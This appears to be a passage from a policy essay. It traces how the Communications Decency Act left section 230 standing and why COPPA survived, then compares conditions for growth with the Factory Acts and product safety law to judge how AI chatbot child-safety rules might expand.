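COPPA at least protected some children. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 turned out worse for its supporters, because the courts struck down its main rules for protecting minors and left in place a provision that shields internet companies from lawsuits.

Senator James Exon wanted to make it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. Two members of the House, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, thought parents and companies would do better than prosecutors at keeping such material away from children. But in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York court had held that an online service could be liable for a defamatory post because the service moderated its message boards to keep them suitable for families. In an earlier case, a court had ruled that a service that didn't review posts was not liable. A company that tried to protect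 children could therefore face more liability than one that ignored the problem.

Cox and Wyden's answer became section 230. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users post and protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. The House approved their proposal 420 to 4 in August 1995, and Congress later put it in the same law as the indecency rules. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency rules in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997 but left section 230 in place because nobody had challenged it.

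Judges then read section 230 broadly. In November 1997 a federal appeals court held in *Zeran v. America Online* that the law protected a company even after someone had told the company that a post was false. In 2001 Florida's Supreme Court applied the same reasoning and ruled that section 230 barred a mother's claim against America Online. She alleged that a man had used the company's chat rooms to market sexual images of her 11-year-old son. A campaign to protect children thus left platforms with less legal responsibility, including toward children.

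Congress might have passed some kind of immunity even without a push to ban indecency, since the Prodigy ruling already worried companies. Section 230's sponsors also offered it as a better way to protect families, so it was not a concession that industry slipped into a child-protection bill. But the case shows why the provisions attached to a child safety law matter. If a chatbot law limits both what a model may tell children and lawsuits, a First Amendment challenge could remove the limits on speech and leave the limits on lawsuits.

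In October 1998, Congress passed two online child-protection laws in one spending bill. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) regulates what companies collect about children. The Child Online Protection Act restricted commercial websites' display of material harmful to minors, and courts kept it from ever taking effect. COPPA survived, probably because it doesn't regulate what anyone may publish or read.

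### Conditions for growth

The table compares the privacy case with the two laws that grew most clearly out of narrower ones. It omits the Communications Decency Act because the courts struck down its protections for minors before they could be expanded.

| Condition | British factories | US household products | US online privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Could companies separate children cheaply? | No, because mills needed children's labor to run | Often, because a toy rule needn't affect lawnmowers | Yes, by asking for a date of birth |
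| Did officials report on gaps? | Yes, regularly | Yes, once and thoroughly | Yes, until the FTC changed its position in 2001 |
| Did companies want uniform rules? | Some did, to restrain their rivals | Some probably did, to avoid differing state laws | Little need in 2000; many did after 2018, but through preemption |
| Did a disaster or other shock intervene? | A slump weakened the case against shorter hours | No single disaster | September 11 drew attention away, and later data scandals weren't enough |

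The idea that laws stay narrow when companies can cheaply treat children separately fits very well with factory laws, which expanded, and privacy laws, which didn't. But product safety law expanded even though companies could treat toys separately from other goods. A law may therefore expand more easily when companies can't separate the products it covers, but this doesn't seem to be necessary.

The FTC's experience also shows that an agency can document a gap in the law without getting it closed. Its 2000 report was as detailed as anything the factory inspectors wrote, but Congress did not act on it, and the agency's next chairman then withdrew the request for legislation. A legal duty to report, like the factory inspectors', would make it harder for a new agency head to drop the subject.

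Disasters can lead legislatures to act quickly. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, many of them children, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. Privacy has had scandals but no comparable disaster. In 2018 the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, which led to hearings in Congress but no general federal privacy law. People injured by the misuse of data are much harder to identify than people poisoned by a medicine.

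COPPA's age also complicates the comparison, because the law is only 28 years old. Britain's first factory law was the same age in 1830, and someone judging it then would have seen a handful of badly enforced rules for children in cotton mills and concluded that it had failed to expand.

On these conditions, child safety laws for AI look more like COPPA than like the Factory Acts. Age checks let a company restrict a chatbot only for minors, and restrictions such as a ban on flirting with them don't change the model's dangerous capabilities, such as its knowledge of virology. Only a rule on testing or changing the model itself would be hard to confine to children. AI companies mostly seek uniform rules through preemption, as many companies did with privacy after 2018, and few American agencies have a duty to report on gaps in the law. A catastrophe caused by AI would probably move Congress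 faster than a data scandal has, but frontier regulation is meant to prevent such a catastrophe.
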